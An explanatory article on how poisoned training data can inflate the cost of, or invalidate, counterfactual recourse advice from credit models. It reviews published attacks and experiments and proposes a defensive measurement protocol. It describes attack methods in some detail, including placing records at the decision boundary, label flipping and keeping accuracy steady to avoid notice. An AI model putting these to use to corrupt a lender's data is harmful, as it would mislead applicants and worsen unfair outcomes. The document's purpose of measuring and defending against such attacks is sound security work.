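# Defending counterfactual explanations against poisoned training data

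## Counterfactual explanations, recourse and poisoned training data

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different about a person for a model to reach another decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a lender that refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The explanation uses only facts about the applicant, so the lender does not have to explain a model that may have millions of parameters. Counterfactuals can help people understand or contest a decision, and can also serve as advice.

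A counterfactual that advises someone how to turn a refusal into an approval is called recourse. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) had credit in mind when they defined recourse, in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. Lenders in the United States must send anyone they refuse a notice with the principal reason, and Ustun and colleagues proposed that the notice also list exact changes that would lead to approval.

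That definition assumes a fixed model, but a lender fits its model to records of past borrowers and refits it from time to time, so the advice depends on what those records contain. Someone who can tamper with the records can change the advice without touching the model directly. This tampering is called data poisoning. Researchers had studied it for years as a threat to predictions before *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) examined its effect on recourse.

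### The cheapest change that flips the decision

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, write the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{x'} \; cost(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(x') \neq M(x)$$

Here $x$ stands for the person's current features, $x'$ for the changed ones and $M$ for the model. A counterfactual is valid for a model if that model gives the favourable decision once the person has made the change, and the constraint requires this. The objective is to minimise the cost of recourse, which is the size of the advised change under some chosen measure. The model's decision switches at its decision boundary. The lowest-cost valid counterfactual lies on that boundary or just across it, so moving the boundary also changes the advice.

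Suppose a lender gives each applicant an income score and a savings score and approves those whose scores add up to at least 5. If the cost of recourse is the sum of the absolute changes in the scores, an applicant at (2, 2) faces a minimum cost of 1, whether they raise income, savings or both. If poisoned records push the threshold to 5.5, the minimum cost rises to 1.5. The increase relative to a model trained on clean data is the cost inflation, here 50%. For an applicant at (2.4, 2.4), the cost rises from 0.2 to 0.7, an inflation of 250%, so a percentage means little without knowing how far from the boundary applicants started.

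The comparison must also follow the same applicants under both models. Suppose a second applicant is at (2.6, 2.6), with a total of 5.2. The clean model approves this applicant, but the poisoned model refuses them and requires a rise of 0.3. The average required rise among refused applicants falls from 1 to 0.9, even though the poisoning left both applicants worse off.

Few models allow an exact solution of the optimisation problem, so most generators replace the constraint with a penalty. Wachter and colleagues minimise

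$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $f$ is the model's score, $y'$ the score the person wants and $d$ the distance, and they raise $\lambda$ step by step until the result comes close enough to $y'$. For $d$ they suggest the sum of absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a record from the median), so that a change in a widely varying feature counts for less. This choice matters more than it may seem. Wachter and colleagues asked what would bring one law student's predicted grade down to the average. With plain squared distance the search cut the student's earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely touched the entrance exam. With the weighted distance it left the grade average alone and lowered the exam score from 39 to 34.

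The deviations are computed from the training data, so an attacker can tamper with them too. Poison that widens the spread of savings scores makes a given rise in savings count as a smaller change, even if the decision boundary doesn't move. Anyone measuring cost inflation should therefore fix the distance measure using data they trust.

A low-cost counterfactual can still be useless if it is implausible or not actionable. Plausibility is the degree to which a counterfactual resembles records that occur in real data. Actionability requires that it change only what the person can change, in a realistic direction. Ustun and colleagues build actionability into the problem as a set of allowed actions, and where no allowed action leads to approval, they say that the model provides no recourse to that person. They add that a classifier may provide recourse at one threshold but not at a stricter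 one. Suppose the applicant at (2, 2) cannot raise income and can raise savings to 3.2 at most. This applicant has recourse at a threshold of 5, which requires a savings score of 3, but not at 5.5. An average of finite costs at the stricter threshold would leave this applicant out.

### Four counterfactual generators

A counterfactual generator is an algorithm that takes a model and a person's features and returns a counterfactual. Artelt and colleagues tested their poisoning against four generators, chosen because they are popular and work quite differently.

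The *nearest training sample* method returns the closest training record that has the desired decision. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) describes the What-If Tool, an interactive program that works this way. The suggested record is real, which helps plausibility, but reaching it usually requires a larger change than just crossing the decision boundary.

*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) presents *DiCE*, a method that returns several counterfactuals at once so that a person can choose among them. Its loss function adds together a penalty for missing the wanted decision and the counterfactuals' average distance from the applicant, then subtracts a term that grows as the counterfactuals spread apart. Mothilal and colleagues assume that the model does not change over time.

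*FACE*, short for feasible and actionable counterfactual explanations (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019), treats training records as the nodes of a graph and links those that lie close together. It weights the links so that a path through sparsely populated regions counts as longer, then finds the shortest paths to records that the model approves with enough confidence and that lie in dense enough regions. The applicant receives the intermediate steps as well as the final counterfactual.

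*Prototype-guided search* is a penalty search like that of Wachter and colleagues, but it also pulls the counterfactual towards a typical member of the wanted class. In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) first use the model to label a sample of training records. If a compressed representation of the data is available, the prototype is the average, in that representation, of the nearest records in the wanted class. Otherwise, it is a single nearby record from that class.

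All four methods depend on the training data through the model. Three also use training records directly to choose a counterfactual. The nearest-sample method and FACE select one of the records, while prototype-guided search moves toward an average of records or a single record. DiCE uses the training set directly only to scale its distances. A poisoned record can therefore change some of the advice without moving the model's decision boundary.

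### What an attacker can do to the records

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022) defines poisoning as manipulation of the training data that compromises a model's performance at test time. For recourse, we need a wider definition: adding, changing, relabelling or removing training records to alter the trained model. An attacker who wants to make advice harder to follow may prefer to leave accuracy unchanged, since a drop would attract attention. Artelt and colleagues list preserved accuracy among the properties that poisoning should have, along with using few records and keeping them realistic. The poisoning budget is the number or share of records that the attacker can affect.

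Attackers' budgets come with different kinds of access to the training data. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) distinguishes insertion, deletion and modification of records. It helps a lender to split modification into relabelling a record and editing its features, because labels and features often come from different sources. For example, the applicant states an income, while a collection agency may report whether the borrower repaid.

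A small training set shows what each kind of access can do. Two past borrowers defaulted, at (1, 2) and (2, 2), and two repaid, at (3, 3) and (3, 4). Their totals are 3, 4, 6 and 7. The learning rule puts the threshold halfway between the highest total among those who defaulted and the lowest among those who repaid, which gives 5 on clean data.

| Access | Change to one record | New threshold | Cost for the applicant at (2, 2) |
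|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 5 | 1 |
| Insert | add a defaulted loan at (2, 3) | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Relabel | mark the repaid loan at (3, 3) as defaulted | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Edit | move the defaulted loan at (2, 2) to (2, 3) | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Delete | remove the repaid loan at (3, 3) | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Real training sets are far less brittle, since thousands of records together determine the boundary, but the effects go in the same direction. Relabelling does the most damage here because it replaces a good borrower with a bad one at the same point. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* notes more generally that deleting some records and inserting the same number of new ones is equivalent to modifying that many records.

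Insertion is the easiest kind of access to get. According to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), an attacker who has not breached the defender's database can normally only inject new records, for instance where the defender collects data from untrusted sources. Against a lender, that might mean recruiting people to take out small loans and default on them. Editing and deletion usually require a way into the database. Relabelling is harder than insertion but easier than editing or deletion, because a dishonest supplier of repayment outcomes can do it without breaking in. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) notes that many attacks on ordinary classifiers flip labels to degrade the model with as few modifications as possible, and that others manipulate input features, such as the keywords that spam filters rely on.

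The choice of generator determines which of these changes an applicant notices. Before any attack, the nearest-sample method sends the applicant at (2, 2) to the repaid loan at (3, 3), a total increase of 2 across the two features. The inserted default raises the boundary to 5.5, which (3, 3) still clears, so this advice still requires an increase of 2, while advice to step just over the boundary requires a 50% larger increase than before. If the attacker instead deletes (3, 3), the nearest approved record is (3, 4), which requires an increase of 3.

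The effect of poisoning also depends on how the method chooses a counterfactual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which the method picks the closest training record for which the model *predicts* a different decision. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) instead picks the closest record whose *stored label* differs from the model's prediction for the applicant. The two mostly agree on clean data. But if an attacker marks the defaulted loan at (1, 2) as repaid, a generator that uses stored labels will advise the applicant at (2, 2) to lower their income score by 1, even if robust training holds the lender's threshold at 5. The model will refuse the applicant if they follow this advice, so robust training protects the predictions here but not the advice.

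### Three harms, and why one defence may miss two of them

Artelt and colleagues concentrate on cost. In their definition, a set of added records poisons recourse if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \phi}\big[\theta(CF(x, h_{\text{poisoned}}))\big] > \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \phi}\big[\theta(CF(x, h_{\text{clean}}))\big]$$

where $CF$ is the generator, $h$ the trained model, $\theta$ the cost and $\phi$ a distribution that picks out the people under attack. That may be everyone the model refuses, one subgroup or a single person. Inflated cost is the plainest harm. The applicant at (2, 2) asks for advice after the attack, hears 1.5, finds the extra 1.5 and gets the loan. The advice was valid. It was also half as expensive again as it should have been.

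Advice can be correct when a lender gives it but invalid by the time the applicant acts on it. Suppose another applicant at (2, 2) asks before the attack, is told to raise the total by 1, and returns with a total of 5. If the lender has since refitted its model on poisoned data and the threshold is now 5.5, the applicant is rejected despite following the advice. Removing the poison can also invalidate earlier advice. If the poison had *lowered* the threshold to 4.5, the lender would have told applicants like this one that a rise of 0.5 was enough, and those who followed that advice would be rejected once the lender found the bad records and refitted the model.

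Poisoning can also do harm by widening the gap in recourse costs between groups. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, call a model recourse fair if the average cost of recourse for refused members of a protected group differs from that for other refused people by no more than a set tolerance. For example, two groups of equal size might have all their refused applicants at (2, 2), and the model might be able to tell the groups apart from a recorded attribute or a proxy such as a postcode. If poison raises the threshold to 5.5 for one group and lowers it to 4.5 for the other, their recourse costs become 1.5 and 0.5. The average cost is still 1, but the gap between the groups has grown from 0 to 1.

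These differences matter when a lender picks a defence. An alarm on average cost would miss the attack just described. A rule requiring equal costs for the two groups would catch it, but would miss a uniform shift to 5.5, under which everyone's cost is 1.5 and the gap stays at zero. To keep advice valid, the lender could honour all the advice it has already given, which protects the earlier applicant but leaves the next one with a cost of 1.5. Or it could build in a margin and tell people to aim for 5.6. That advice would stay valid after the move to 5.5, but the applicant at (2, 2) would face a cost of 1.6 even if no attack ever came. The additional 0.6 is the clean premium, the extra cost that a defence imposes in the absence of an attack. Once the model has been trained on the poisoned data, the lender would use the same margin to tell new applicants to aim for 6.1, at a cost of 2.1, so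 the margin adds to the inflation caused by the attack.

### When the model's owner can be the defender

Published work on unreliable recourse covers three situations that are easy to confuse because people get bad advice in all of them. They differ in who causes the problem and in what the model's owner wants. Vassilev's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, from the US standards institute NIST, lists control over the training set and control of the model as separate attacker capabilities, a distinction that largely separates the three situations.

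An outsider who poisons the data has some control over the training set but none over the rest of the system. Artelt and colleagues assume an attacker who can add records, query the model for predictions and compute closest counterfactuals, without any knowledge of the model's internals. The lender decides which records to accept, how to train, which counterfactual generator to use and when to release a new model, and it wants the decision boundary that clean data would have produced. "Outsider" refers more to interests than to employment, so it includes a clerk who secretly edits repayment records, provided the lender would stop the clerk if it knew.

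Slack and colleagues study a model owner who is the adversary. The owner trains a model that appears to offer two groups similar recourse when an auditor checks it, but offers one group much easier recourse after a small secret change to the inputs. The deception lies in the training objective, so the training records can be clean, and asking the owner to screen them would be pointless. Only the auditor is in a position to defend applicants, and must work from the finished model without having chosen the data or the training method.

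Ordinary retraining can invalidate recourse without an adversary. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) fitted a model, collected its advice, fitted a second model of the same type on newer or otherwise shifted data, and counted how much of the advice the second model rejected. Shifts over time, shifts between places and corrections to the data could all invalidate recourse. Rawal and colleagues also show that when model shifts average out to zero, advice that asks for smaller changes is more likely to fail. In the lender's case, an applicant who lands exactly on 5 is rejected if the threshold rises at all. Features that change in steps leave more room for the threshold to move. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) gives the example of a yes-or-no feature coded 0 or 1, where advice to acquire the feature survives every shift that keeps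 the threshold below 1 but fails for everyone once the threshold reaches 1.

Applicants can even cause such a shift by following the advice they are given. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers partly on their activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. If the company advises rejected candidates to be more active there, and many of them use a tool that posts code automatically, activity stops indicating skill, and the next model may give it no weight.

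An owner in this position has obligations to people who relied on its earlier advice, but no attacker to defend against. If a recession means that borrowers with a total of 5.2 really do default, then 5.5 is the right threshold, and a lender that filtered those defaults out of its training data would return to the old, less demanding advice and make bad loans as a result. Poisoning can also raise the threshold from 5 to 5.5, so a lender that sees this change after a refit has to examine the records that caused it to tell whether it was attacked or the economy worsened.

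## Measuring how far poisoned records raise the cost of recourse

A lender can measure how vulnerable its advice is to poisoning by attacking a copy of its own system. It adds poisoned records to the training data, refits the model, and compares the changes the same applicants would have to make under the clean and poisoned models. Artelt and colleagues designed an attack that suits this test. *Information Fusion* published an extended version of their 2024 preprint in February 2026. The attack raised the cost of recourse in nearly every setting they tried, but it is harder to tell from their results how much it would raise the cost for a particular lender's applicants, partly because the main table omits the cost before the attack.

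### One definition at three levels

In Artelt and colleagues' definition of recourse poisoning, the level of the attack depends on where $\phi$, the distribution of targeted people, puts its weight. In a local attack all the weight falls on one refused applicant $x_0$, and the condition becomes

$$\theta(CF(x_0, h_{\text{poisoned}})) > \theta(CF(x_0, h_{\text{clean}}))$$

Subgroup and global attacks keep the average over all the targeted people. Someone who attacks one person or one group would also like to leave everybody else's costs alone. If $\phi'$ describes the untargeted people, this means

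$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \phi'}\big[\theta(CF(x, h_{\text{poisoned}}))\big] \approx \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \phi'}\big[\theta(CF(x, h_{\text{clean}}))\big]$$

An attack counts as successful if it raises the average cost of recourse by as little as 0.01, even if it lowers the cost for some of its targets. A defender therefore needs to know how large the rise is and whom it affects.

### What one record does to a nearest-neighbour model

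Artelt and colleagues prove that adding a single record is enough to raise a person's cost of recourse under a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each person the label of the closest training record. The theorem applies to a refused person whose own record is in the training data. The added record is also labelled as refused and is placed exactly at the point on the decision boundary closest to that person. The theorem assumes that this point is unique and that the cost is a p-norm, a family of distances that includes the sum of absolute changes and straight-line distance.

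A one-dimensional example shows why this works. A refused record is at 2 and an approved one is at 6. The boundary lies halfway between them, at 4, so an applicant at 2 has to gain 2. If the attacker adds a refused record at 4, the boundary moves to 5, halfway between 4 and 6. The applicant now has to gain 3, an inflation of 50%.

The theorem fails without the uniqueness assumption. Suppose there is also an approved record at −2. The applicant can then cross the boundary at 4 or at 0, for a cost of 2 either way, so blocking the crossing at 4 doesn't raise the cost. If the extra record is at −2.2 instead, the left-hand crossing costs 2.1 and the theorem applies again, but the attack raises the cost only from 2 to 2.1. The theorem guarantees that the cost rises, but it gives no lower bound on the increase.

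The assumption that the person's own record is in the training data matters less. A refused applicant may not be in the data, since a lender's repayment records describe people it approved. Under a 1-nearest-neighbour rule, adding a refused record can change points from approved to refused but not the reverse, so nobody's cost of recourse falls. The new record also changes the area right around the applicant's old crossing point to refused, so the cost must rise for any refused applicant with a unique closest crossing, whether or not the training data include them.

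Each additional record moves the boundary less. A second refused record at 5 moves it to 5.5, and a third at 5.5 moves it to 5.75. Points closest to the approved record at 6 are still approved, so insertion can't raise this applicant's cost above 4 unless the attacker places a refused record at exactly 6 and the tie goes to the refused label.

Relabelling existing records removes this limit. Suppose the next approved record is at 9. An attacker who marks the record at 6 as refused moves the boundary to 7.5, and the applicant's cost rises from 2 to 5.5. The journal version of the paper adds an experiment on this attack, called label flipping. A lender should measure label flipping separately from insertion, because one corrupted label can do more damage than many added records and because different people can carry out each attack, as in the earlier lending example.

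### What the linear theorem assumes

Artelt and colleagues' other theorem concerns a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the two classes with a straight boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest records on either side. The empty strip between those records is the margin. Write the model's score as $w^\top x + b$, so that the boundary is at 0 and the edges of the margin are at −1 and 1. If the training data are linearly separable, this set of records, all labelled as refused, raises the cost for every refused applicant:

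$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{poison}} = \{(x, -1) : -w^\top x - b \geq 1 - \xi\}, \qquad \xi \in (0, 1)$$

Artelt and colleagues describe these as the samples inside the margin. The formula also includes every point deeper in the refused region, but those points have no effect because an SVM's boundary depends only on the records nearest to it.

After the attack, refused records have scores up to $-(1-\xi)$, while the nearest approved record is still at 1. The new boundary is halfway between these scores, at $\xi/2$ on the old scale. Since $\xi$ is less than 1 and the margin is 2 wide, the boundary moves by less than a quarter of the margin's width. In the one-dimensional example, the margin runs from 2 to 6, so the boundary can approach 5 but not reach it.

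Real credit data rarely separate cleanly, and the poison in the theorem is an infinite set. Artelt and colleagues expect that a small subset would often be enough. A small subset may well raise the average cost, but it doesn't necessarily raise the cost for everyone. Suppose two past borrowers defaulted, at (0, 0) and (0, 10), and one repaid, at (4, 5), where the numbers are again scores for income and savings. The SVM's boundary is at an income score of 2, so applicants at (0, 0) and (0, 10) both face a cost of 2. Now the attacker adds one default at (1, 0), inside the margin, which tilts the boundary. The cost rises to 2.75 for the applicant at (0, 0) but falls to 1.75 for the one at (0, 10). The average rises to 2.25, so this record counts as global poisoning even though one applicant is better off.

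### How the attack picks its records

The theorems suggest putting poisoned records at the decision boundary or slightly beyond it, close to the people the attacker wants to harm. The attack algorithm uses counterfactuals to find those places.

It starts with a sample of targeted people, all refused, and computes a counterfactual for each to estimate their distance from the boundary. It then repeatedly draws one of these people at random, favouring those close to the boundary, and generates several different counterfactuals for that person. Along each one, it places new records at

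$$z = x + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \alpha \geq 1$$

where $x$ is the person and $\delta$ the advised change. With $\alpha = 1$ the record sits where the advice leads, and with a larger $\alpha$ it sits past that point. Every new record gets the unfavourable label.

The lender from the earlier example approves applicants whose scores total at least 5. For an applicant at (2, 2), three of the counterfactuals that require the smallest total change are (3, 2), (2, 3) and (2.5, 2.5). The algorithm would add a default at each of these points. With $\alpha = 1.5$ it would add three more, at (3.5, 2), (2, 3.5) and (2.75, 2.75), each with a total of 5.5. In the four-record training set from that example, a default at a total of 5 raises the threshold to 5.5, and one at 5.5 raises it to 5.75.

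The attack requires no access to the model beyond predictions and counterfactuals, and a lender that offers recourse to anyone who applies provides both.

Each draw in the algorithm adds several records, so the budget is larger than the number of draws. With three counterfactuals and two values of $\alpha$, ten draws add 60 records. The pseudocode in Artelt and colleagues' first preprint gives the new records the label 1, defined there as the favourable outcome. But the attack requires the label of the targeted people, which the later version uses.

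The algorithm also doesn't search for the most harmful set of records, and it doesn't check accuracy or the cost of recourse for untargeted people as it runs. Artelt and colleagues argue that a flexible enough model will change little away from the poisoned records. An attacker who searched more thoroughly could probably do more harm, so a measurement made with this algorithm gives a lower bound on exposure.

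### The experiments

Artelt and colleagues tested the attack on three public data sets. Diabetes has 442 patients, and the model predicts how far the disease has progressed after a year. Communities and Crime has 1,994 records with 100 encoded features for predicting whether the crime rate is high or low. German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants, and they used only its seven numerical features. They fitted a linear SVM, a random forest and a neural network to each data set, and measured the cost of recourse as the sum of absolute feature changes. They used five-fold cross-validation, training each model on four fifths of the data and generating counterfactual explanations for the rest. They varied the share of poisoned records from 5% to 70%.

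Artelt and colleagues built all the poison with DiCE, generating three counterfactuals per draw, and tested it against DiCE and the other three generators. The table gives the median rise in the cost of recourse under global poisoning. The percentage beside each generator is the share of poison they report as necessary for a significant increase.

| Model | Data set | Nearest sample, 10% | DiCE, 10% | Prototypes, 20% | FACE, 40% |
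|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Credit | 4.94 | 7.59 | 8.33 | −0.91 |
| Linear SVM | Diabetes | 2.28 | 2.23 | 2.46 | −0.03 |
| Linear SVM | Crime | 9.81 | 9.45 | 14.22 | 15.24 |
| Random forest | Credit | 3.56 | 4.90 | 6.05 | 2.35 |
| Random forest | Diabetes | 0.64 | 0.91 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
| Random forest | Crime | 4.32 | 6.85 | 13.65 | 11.17 |
| Neural network | Credit | 1.06 | 1.93 | 0.38 | 2.36 |
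| Neural network | Diabetes | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Neural network | Crime | 5.18 | 6.65 | 9.04 | 11.81 |

The cost of recourse rose in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all used FACE, two on the SVM and one on the random forest. The attack also needed more poisoned records against FACE and prototype-guided search than against the other two methods, which Artelt and colleagues tentatively attribute to both methods' emphasis on plausibility. They add that FACE may require a different attack, so these figures may overstate its robustness.

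Artelt and colleagues tested local poisoning on a much smaller scale, because the whole attack has to run again for every person. They tried only the neural network on the Diabetes dataset, targeting each refused person in the test data in turn, and again found higher costs of recourse. Local poisoning therefore has the least evidence, even though it is the level at which an attacker needs the fewest records.

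For subgroups, they poisoned one protected group and measured how much the cost gap between groups grew. They report a weaker effect than under global poisoning, and DiCE and prototypes needed far more poison (40% and 50%). With DiCE and the SVM on Credit, 40% poison widened the gap by only 0.08, whereas 10% global poison had raised the cost by 7.59. But the nearest-sample method and FACE had the same share of poison in both tests, and in 9 of their 18 combinations the gap grew by more than the cost had risen under global poisoning. For the nearest-sample method with the neural network on Crime, the gap grew by 9.06, against a global rise of 5.18. A lender that uses the nearest-sample method or FACE shouldn't assume that its groups are safe from a targeted attack.

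Overlap between the groups probably accounts for much of the weakness elsewhere. A theorem about neighbouring applicants in Artelt and colleagues' first preprint explains why. Suppose two refused applicants are 0.5 apart and poisoning raises the first applicant's minimum cost to 3. The second applicant's minimum cost must then be at least 2.5. Otherwise, the first could move 0.5 to the second's position and follow the second's route for a total cost below 3. An attacker therefore can't create a large difference in cost between applicants who are close together, at least when both can make the same changes and the model applies the same boundary to both.

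The subgroup score can also make a successful attack look like a failure, because it uses the absolute size of the gap between the groups' costs. Suppose the cost of recourse on clean data is 3 for one group and 2 for the other. If an attack raises the second group's cost to 3.5, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.5 and the attack scores −0.5, even though the second group's cost rose by 75%. This matters in practice because Artelt and colleagues note that the groups' costs often differed considerably before any poisoning.

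Predictive performance fell as the share of poisoned records grew, and it fell more under global attacks than under local or subgroup ones. Global attacks also have the clearest effect on the cost of recourse, so the attacks that raise it most clearly are the ones a lender is most likely to notice from accuracy alone. But the two outlier detectors that Artelt and colleagues tried could not reliably identify the poisoned records.

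### Is 10% a small share?

Artelt and colleagues conclude that even "a relatively small amount" of poisoned data significantly increases the cost of recourse. This is certainly true for one person and a nearest-neighbour model, where a single poisoned record is enough, but the experiments on ordinary models support only a weaker claim.

In one fold of German Credit, the training data contain 800 people, so 10% means about 80 false records. For a lender with a million past loans, it would mean 100,000. Someone who plants records by recruiting borrowers to default could not produce nearly that many, though a corrupt supplier of repayment data might. The description of the set-up also doesn't say whether the percentage is a share of the original data or of the combined data. This matters at 40%, where an attacker would add 320 records to the original 800 under the first reading and 533 under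 the second.

The table also doesn't show how serious the increases are. A rise of 4.94 is a 494% increase if recourse originally cost 1, but a 10% increase if it cost 49.4. Some of the paper's plots show costs before and after the attack, but only for selected combinations. Comparing rows is risky without the original costs, because a sum over 100 features in the Crime data will tend to be larger than a sum over seven in the Credit data, with or without an attack. Comparing columns has the further problem that the generators were tested with different amounts of poison.

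The word "significant" also calls for caution, because the main text names no statistical test. The experiments do show that the effect has the same direction across very different models and generators. They leave open what happens at poisoning budgets of 1% or 0.1%, the ones most lenders have reason to worry about.

### When the explanation is for an engineer

The journal version also applies the attack to a water distribution network, where the explanation helps an operator understand an alarm. Sensors measure pressure and flow, and a leak changes both. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis* (2025) describes "counterfactual event fingerprints", which show how the current diagnosis differs from the closest alternative explanation, so that operators can combine the result with their own experience.

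Cost means something different in leak detection, where the operator doesn't have to carry out the change that a counterfactual describes. A larger change therefore takes no extra effort, unlike a higher income target. But if poisoned records move the boundary between "leak" and "no leak", the explanation may involve larger changes or different sensors, and a repair crew could start looking in the wrong place. A defender should therefore record which sensors appear in the explanation and the size of the total change, both before and after poisoning.

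### One row against one prediction

An attacker who wants to change a single prediction can succeed with far fewer poisoned rows. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested one to five poisoned rows against two tabular foundation models, a new type of model that developers train in advance, mostly on synthetic tables. Such a model needs no training on the lender's own data. It reads a set of labelled rows, called the context, and uses them to predict the label of a new row in a single pass.

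Alparslan chose a target row that the model classified correctly, made exact copies of it with the wrong label, and replaced randomly chosen context rows with them. Across 30 data sets, a single copy flipped an average of 53% of predictions in the model TabICL and 65% in TabPFN. Three copies flipped almost all of them. The contexts held 432 to 2,400 rows, so five copies made up at most 1.2% of the rows, and a single copy in the largest context made up about 0.04%.

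Accuracy checks would have missed this, because the models' AUC, which measures how well a model ranks one class above the other, changed by no more than 0.001 on average on the other test rows. Alparslan also ran a control in which the copies had the correct label. Those copies flipped only one prediction across all models, budgets and data sets, so the wrong label caused the damage rather than the duplication itself.

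Among conventional models trained on the same poisoned rows, one copy flipped 98.7% of predictions in a random forest, 52% in CatBoost (another method based on decision trees) and 1.8% in a logistic regression. In Artelt and colleagues' experiments, however, the linear SVM showed the largest rise in cost on every data set with three of the four generators. The missing baselines make that comparison uncertain, but the reversal has a plausible explanation. A linear model has one boundary for everyone, which a single record barely moves but a large batch moves substantially. A random forest can change its predictions near one record and keep the rest the same. A model that a lender picks because it resists one of these attacks could be weak against the other.

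Alparslan attacked predictions and did not run a counterfactual generator, so the effects on recourse described here are untested. The attack should apply most directly to advice an applicant has already received. Suppose a lender tells an applicant exactly which feature values would earn approval, and an attacker who knows them adds a training record with the same values, labeled as a default. If the applicant makes those changes and reapplies, the model may reject them. Such points could be easier to flip than the ones Alparslan tested, because a counterfactual that requires only a small change lies close to the decision boundary, and the predictions that flipped in Alparslan's tests had started closer to it than those that held.

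The effect on cost might still be tiny. Because the damage was almost entirely confined to the target row, a new search could find another approved point a short step away at nearly the same cost. Cost inflation can't be calculated from a flip rate of 65% without running the generator on the poisoned model.

These models also change when a lender has to measure. A poisoned row takes effect as soon as it enters the context, without a training run, and the attacker can delete it after the decision. A lender that tests last night's copy of the database may therefore miss the row. But trying out an attack takes little compute, because each trial needs only a new context and another prediction.

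### A measurement protocol

A lender can combine the large-scale poisoning from Artelt and colleagues with the small, targeted budgets and the control from Alparslan. The protocol below is a proposal based on both papers, and neither tests it as a whole.

The lender picks one set of applicants and uses it for every run. The set should include people the clean model approves. The distance measure and the clean training set should both come from records the lender trusts. If the supposedly clean training set already contains poisoned records, the measured increase in the cost of recourse will be too low.

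Refitting a model changes the cost of recourse a little, even without an attack. To measure this variation, the lender should fit the clean model repeatedly with different random seeds, then do the same after adding as many ordinary, trustworthy records as it plans to add poisoned ones. A rise in cost within the spread of these runs is not evidence of exposure. This control serves the same purpose as Alparslan's correctly labelled copies.

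The poisoning budgets tested should be ones an attacker could reach. For attacks on one person, 1, 5 and 20 records are sensible starting points. For global and subgroup attacks, the lender might try 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, reporting the number of records next to each percentage. Insertion and relabelling need separate runs. Attacks on one person require a new model for each target, so the lender will have to limit these tests to a random sample of perhaps 50 refused applicants.

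For each poisoning budget, the lender trains the model several times on the poisoned data and runs the same generator, with the same settings, on the same applicants. It also helps to search directly for the lowest-cost valid change. If the generator's cost rises while the lowest-cost change stays the same, the poison has affected how the generator selects its advice without moving the decision boundary.

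**Report cost as a ratio.** For an applicant $i$ whom both models refuse, the ratio is

$$r_i = \frac{c_i^{\text{poisoned}}}{c_i^{\text{clean}}}$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of recourse. Applicants very close to the boundary can produce huge ratios from small changes, so the lender should also divide the total cost under the poisoned model by the total cost under the clean one. For the earlier applicants at (2, 2) and (2.4, 2.4), the individual ratios are 1.5 and 3.5, with a mean of 2.5, but the ratio of the totals is 2.2 to 1.2, or about 1.83. A median and a 90th percentile are worth reporting too, because an attack on a minority of applicants can leave the median where it was.

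Cost ratios leave out two groups of people. People whom the clean model approves but the poisoned model refuses have a cost of zero under the clean model, so their ratio is undefined. People with no allowed route to approval have no finite cost. The results should include separate counts of both groups, and of people whose earlier advice no longer leads to approval under the poisoned model.

The lender should record the median cost of recourse for each group and keep the sign when subtracting one from the other. The results show which group lost out and reveal when an attack on the better-off group has made the gap look smaller.

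Tracking accuracy overall and by group helps show which attacks ordinary monitoring would catch. A steep fall in accuracy at some budget suggests that monitoring would catch an attack of that size, but steady accuracy doesn't rule out harm. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes a poisoning attack that targets predictions rather than recourse. It aims to preserve overall performance while widening the difference in outcomes between groups, so that a defender who doesn't monitor fairness will not detect it.

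The lender can then plot the ratio of total costs against the number of poisoned records and see where it leaves the range of the clean runs. Suppose the ratio leaves that range at 200 inserted records but at only 15 changed labels. If a single debt collector reports the outcomes of thousands of loans, changed labels are the more urgent problem, and the lender should check that collector's reports first.

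## Screening the training data before the model is fitted

Data sanitisation means removing or relabelling suspicious training records before fitting the model. For example, a lender that suspects one of its suppliers of sending false repayment reports could try to find and remove them. A practical advantage is that the model and the counterfactual generator stay the same. But sanitisation worked badly when Artelt and colleagues tested it against their own poison, mostly because of where the poisoned records lay in the data.

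### What the screens look for

Some screens look for records with unusual combinations of feature values. An isolation forest picks a feature and a cut-off value at random, splits the records there, and repeats this until every record is alone. A record far from the rest ends up alone after a few cuts, so the method averages the number of cuts over many random trees and flags records with low averages. The local outlier factor compares how tightly records are packed around a given record with how tightly they are packed around its nearest neighbours. A record just outside a dense cluster gets a high score, while one in an evenly sparse region does not. In their usual form both methods use only the features, so a defaulted loan and a repaid loan with identical features get identical scores.

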